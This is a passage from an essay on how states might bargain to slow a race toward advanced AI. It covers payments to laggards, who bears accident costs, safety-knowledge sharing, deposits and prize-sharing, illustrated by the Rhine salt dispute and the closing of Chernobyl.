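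Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and much of his article is about what happens when it is costly. If states can't strike a deal, who holds the right affects whether the system gets built as well as who pays. A builder with a right to build will go ahead at every spillover share in the table, while one that must pay for the risk will stop once *s* passes 0.375.

### Victim pays or polluter pays

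Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The case for applying it to AI is that the builder gets the rewards, knows most about the danger and is best placed to reduce it. If the potential victims pay for restraint instead, a builder can profit from being dangerous. What they can offer also depends on their wealth. A poor country that stood to lose half its annual output might be unable to match an offer from a rich country that stood to lose a fraction of a percent.

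The case for letting potential victims pay is mostly practical. No court can force a superpower to compensate anyone, and a state ruined by its own accident would be unable to pay. A group of worried states could offer money now, without first settling who is in the right.

A non-builder's losses from competition and from an accident deserve different treatment. Countries don't normally compensate one another for competing well. Japan, for example, owed American carmakers nothing for building better cars. A state that wants to stop an AI project only because it fears the competition should therefore expect to pay. A state that might suffer from another country's accident has a much stronger claim, since it didn't choose to take the risk and would gain little if the project succeeded. If the builder meant to use its system to dominate other states by force, those states would also have a grievance,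 but of a different kind.

On this view, if a project's accidents would harm only the state building it, other states that want to stop it should pay for that restraint. The builder should bear more of the cost as more of the harm would spread to other states.

### Paying a laggard to give up

The payment a laggard would need to quit the race depends on whether the leader keeps building. Suppose the laggard expects to gain 50 by staying in, and its project would cause 40 in expected accident damage at home. If accidents harm only the state that causes them, quitting saves the laggard all 40, so it will quit for 10.

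If accidents harm everyone, the leader's project endangers the laggard too. When both projects would fail for the same reason, the laggard gains no safety by quitting, and its price is 50. If half the harm spreads, the price is 30. (If the projects would fail for separate reasons, quitting removes most of the laggard's own risk, and the price stays close to 10.)

The leader's reasons for paying a rival to stop depend on whom an accident would harm. If it would harm only the state that caused it, the leader pays only to protect its prize. If the harm would spread, paying also makes the leader safer, because one fewer project can go wrong and the leader is under less pressure to rush its own.

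If an accident would harm only the state that builds the system, the leading state can pay a lagging rival little to stop, and states that build nothing have no claim to compensation for accident risk. If an accident would harm the whole world, the leader may have to pay the rival much more, and the states that build nothing have a claim against the leader. The leader might then have to pay its rival to stop and compensate everyone else for its own continued development.

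### Why the bargain may fail

A state might threaten to build just to collect money. A country whose expected accident damage is 120 has no reason to build a system worth 100, but if it can convince others that the damage is only 40, it can demand at least 60 not to build. Paying one state may also tempt others to start projects. The payers could make offers only to states that already have the chips and engineers to compete, though that would give other states a reason to buy chips. If the builder had to pay instead, non-builders would gain by exaggerating how much an accident would harm them.

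Each non-builder may also leave the others to pay, much as members might leave the proposed coalition. If half the harm spreads, stopping the builder is worth 30 to each of the four non-builders, and 15 from each would cover the price of 60. But if any three paid 20 each, the fourth would get its 30 for nothing. A rule that nobody pays unless everyone does would help, as the membership threshold would help the coalition, but a non-builder that expects no other pledges still won't offer 60 for something worth 30 to it.

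The payer also needs to know whether the builder has really stopped. Suppose an outside party holds the payment and hands it over only if inspectors find no secret project. A state that cheats without being caught keeps both the payment and its gain of 60 from building, while a state that is caught gets neither. If the payment is 60, cheating has the higher expected gain unless inspectors would catch it at least half the time. If the payment is 90, a 40% chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Paying more than the minimum can therefore make up for weaker inspections.

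The payers could also cheat, because they have less reason to keep paying once a builder has dismantled its data centers and lost its engineers.

### Salt in the Rhine

Governments have faced many of these problems over pollution. From 1931, French potash mines in Alsace drained waste salt into the Rhine, which carried it through Germany to the Netherlands. *International water negotiations under asymmetry* (Dieperink, 2010) traces the resulting dispute, which stayed on the Dutch diplomatic agenda for more than 70 years.

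The mines had previously piled the salt beside their pits, where it contaminated the local groundwater. Discharging it into the Rhine moved most of the harm from France to the Netherlands, which draws about 65% of its fresh water from the river. Salt spoils the taste of drinking water, corrodes pipes and harms greenhouse crops. The French mines were the largest single source. In 1960 they contributed 85 of the 265 kilograms of chloride that crossed the Dutch border every second, and German coal mines and French and German soda factories together added another 100.

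Dutch negotiators gave up on the polluter-pays principle fairly early. France said the mines could not afford to clean up, and the Dutch government doubted it would win in court. Damage in the Netherlands came to about 25 million guilders (€11 million), so Dieperink thinks it was rational for the Netherlands to offer money. In 1972, ministers from the Rhine states agreed to keep 60 kilograms a second out of the river at a projected cost of 100 million francs (€15 million). The Netherlands would pay 34%, Germany and France 30% each, and Switzerland, which lies upstream of the mines, 6%.

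Storing the salt on land turned out to cost about five times as much as planned. The Rhine Chlorides Convention of 1976 therefore provided for injecting it 1,800 meters underground. The first stage would remove 20 kilograms a second for 132 million francs, of which France's partners would pay 70%.

They paid soon after adopting the convention, hoping France would act faster. But people in Alsace feared for their groundwater, and in December 1979 the French government decided not to submit the convention to parliament because it expected to lose the vote. The Dutch government recalled its ambassador, and Switzerland took its money back in 1981. France finally ratified the convention in 1985, but engineers stopped drilling in early 1986 because the rock could not absorb enough salt.

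A 1991 protocol was much less ambitious than the 1972 plan. France would store salt only when the concentration at the Dutch border rose above 200 milligrams per liter, at a cost of no more than 400 million francs. The four states would also share the cost of diverting salty water away from a Dutch lake that supplied drinking water, up to 32.37 million guilders according to the treaty text published by the United Nations. Between 1991 and 1998 France stored about 960,000 tons of salt, which cut its discharges by an average of roughly 3.8 kilograms a second, compared with the 60 that the 1972 plan had aimed for.

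Because France had stored so little salt, it owed the Netherlands a refund, which a tribunal set at 118.9 million francs (€18.1 million) in 2004. The Rhine became less salty, but mostly because other sources of salt shrank. Dieperink says the last mine closed in 2004, while the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine says potash mining stopped around 1998.

The payments went to the French government and the works, but the plan also needed the acceptance of people in Alsace. Injecting the salt would have kept in Alsace a harm that the river had been carrying away. A government that accepted money to stop building AI could face similar resistance from its own companies and their employees.

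Lawsuits eventually achieved some of what payments had not. Dutch growers sued the mines in 1974 and later won favorable rulings at home, and Dutch water companies went to court in France. According to Dieperink, this legal pressure helped make the 1991 compromise possible. In Coase's terms, the right was starting to move from the mines to the people downstream, who then had less reason to pay.

In its 2004 award, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal said that the polluter-pays principle appears in several treaties but is not part of general international law. According to a negotiating document that the tribunal quotes, the states cut salt at the French mines "on behalf of all the polluters" because that was the most cost-effective place to do it. Germany was therefore paying partly for its own pollution, not only as a victim.

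Canada, by contrast, paid the United States for the fumes from the Trail smelter. Payments by the victims are still common. The political scientist Shlomi Dinar, whose count Dieperink cites, found that the downstream state had offered payment in 22 of 27 treaties on pollution that flowed mainly one way.

### Closing Chernobyl

Western governments also paid Ukraine to close the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The explosion in April 1986 destroyed one of its four reactors, but the other three returned to service. Ukraine was short of energy after independence, and in 1993 its parliament voted to keep the plant running. In December 1995 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the European Commission promised about $2.3 billion, some $500 million of it in grants and the rest in loans. Ukraine promised to close the plant by 2000, and it shut down the last reactor on December 15 of that year.

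The two sides argued for years over loans to finish two replacement reactors, which Ukraine completed in 2004 without the large Western loan it had wanted. But Chernobyl did close, and this bargain was easier than the one on the Rhine for several reasons. Another accident would have struck Ukraine itself, so it required less payment to close the plant. Inspectors can easily tell whether a large reactor is running. Above all, electricity from one plant can replace electricity from another, so the payers knew roughly what Ukraine was giving up. Nobody could offer a government a substitute for being the first to build superintelligence, except perhaps a guarantee that no one else would build it.

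After Chernobyl, the money came from states that could afford it, including Japan and the United States, rather than from the countries in the most danger, such as Belarus, which had received the largest share of the fallout in 1986. The Soviet Union had built the plant, but it no longer existed and could not be made to pay.

### Paying with knowledge

Instead of paying its rival, a state can also help make the rival's technology safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so sharing this information protected the United States. A state would have little reason to give such help if a rival's accident harmed only the rival.

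*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) explains why such help has been uneven. The United States shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It withheld more complex systems from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000, but shared them with Russia after 1994. Simple devices are easy to describe, but sharing complex systems requires long contact between scientists, who must trust each other enough to pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets. Methods for controlling advanced AI probably resemble the complex systems more than the simple devices.

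RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same precedent to AI and warns that help with safety could also advance China's capabilities. It suggests that cooperating on topics such as risk management and incident reporting may be safer. Safety help could also raise the price of stopping the builder. If it cut the builder's expected accident damage in the earlier example from 40 to 20, that price would rise from 60 to 80. A state that hopes to buy a complete halt might therefore want to make its offer before it shares its safety methods.

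A leader could also give knowledge in exchange for restraint. In the preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a laggard gives up the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

In each period of their model, two states decide whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states equally. At some unpredictable point, a discovery produces transformative AI. The state that makes it benefits in every later period, while the other state suffers a loss.

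Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

The pact often works only if the leader is ahead by the right amount. When ordinary AI is valuable enough, a laggard will continue its research however far behind it is, and the leader may share only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. In one example, the pact works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if the leader is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race. With lower stakes, the pact in this example fails at every gap, because the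 leader has less to fear from a race. If the laggard's accidents would harm the leader enough, the leader will share even with a distant laggard, but it would not have this reason to share if accidents harmed only the state that caused them.

Stafford and Trager find that a leader can sometimes keep a laggard out of the race by sharing knowledge when cash would fail. If the leader only pays cash, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to return, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal may never begin. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. In other cases, only cash works.

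Neither side needs perfect inspections. If transformative AI is probably many discoveries away, a laggard gains little from secret research, which costs money and could cause an accident that exposed it. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement is fragile because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that shares nothing is cheating or has nothing new to share.

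The paper's main historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could make them. The evidence on the bargain is mixed. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, but one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

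The AI laggard would give up more than countries that gave up nuclear weapons did. States without nuclear weapons live with several nuclear powers that deter one another, and some have an ally's protection. In the model, the laggard concedes transformative AI to a single rival and can do nothing more once that rival succeeds. A government that feared domination more than accidents would want a guarantee that still held after the leader succeeded.

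### Deposits and shared prizes

A share of the winner's prize would be one such guarantee. Tan proposes this remedy in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, along with a deposit that a builder must post in advance and forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate.

Only the state that deploys can lose the deposit, so the deposit works against the cancellation effect. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe would do 200 in damage to each state, the race threshold was 12.5. By Tan's formula, a deposit of 200, equal to one state's damage, raises the threshold to 62.5, the leader's break-even point. A deposit of 400 raises it to 112.5, the joint optimum.

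Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. The proposal is more realistic for severe but survivable accidents, and a smaller deposit would still narrow the gap. The formula also overstates the deposit needed, because it assumes that the leader loses the money only if the system proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance in this example. In the text, the leader forfeits the deposit for deploying without a certificate, whatever happens next. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 40 raises the threshold to 62.5, and a deposit of 80 raises it to 112.5.

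The right deposit also depends on how far an accident would spread. Under Tan's formula with two states, the deposit that makes the leader count all the damage is 2*s* times the damage to the builder, which is zero if the harm is private. Each further country at risk raises the deposit, so if a catastrophe would fully harm six countries, including the two in the race, the deposit would have to be six times the damage to one of them.

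Under a deposit scheme, a superpower would have to let someone else hold its money and judge its system. It might refuse, or conclude that a decisive advantage was worth losing the deposit. Governments could more easily require deposits from their own companies.

Sharing the prize reduces the reward for going first. If the loser receives a quarter of the system's value, the race threshold in the same example rises from 12.5 to 25. It rises to 62.5 with a share of 40% and to 112.5 with a share of about 44%. With an equal split, neither state wants to go first.

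Prize-sharing also helps when accidents would harm only the builder. In the RAND example, if the winner gave the loser 20 of its 100, the gain from accelerating would fall from 24 to 12. An expected accident harm of 20 would then be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. If the harm were fully shared, the game would become a stag hunt, and if only the builder bore it, restraint would be the dominant strategy. Evenly matched rivals lose nothing on average by promising to share, since each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it.

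Tan suggests a treaty version of the windfall clause, a commitment that companies could make in advance to give away profits above some level. A government can enforce such a clause against a company, but no one could enforce the treaty against a winning state with a decisive military advantage. The losing state would therefore need a guarantee beforehand, such as control over part of the computing power. Its own copy of the system would be a stronger guarantee, but would also give a second state a system that might escape.

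Tan would combine prize-sharing with inspections, because a state that saw its rival about to win would have less reason to rush if it expected part of the prize. But a deal between two leading states would not by itself help the four non-builders in the earlier example, who would still face the risk of an accident and get no share of the prize.
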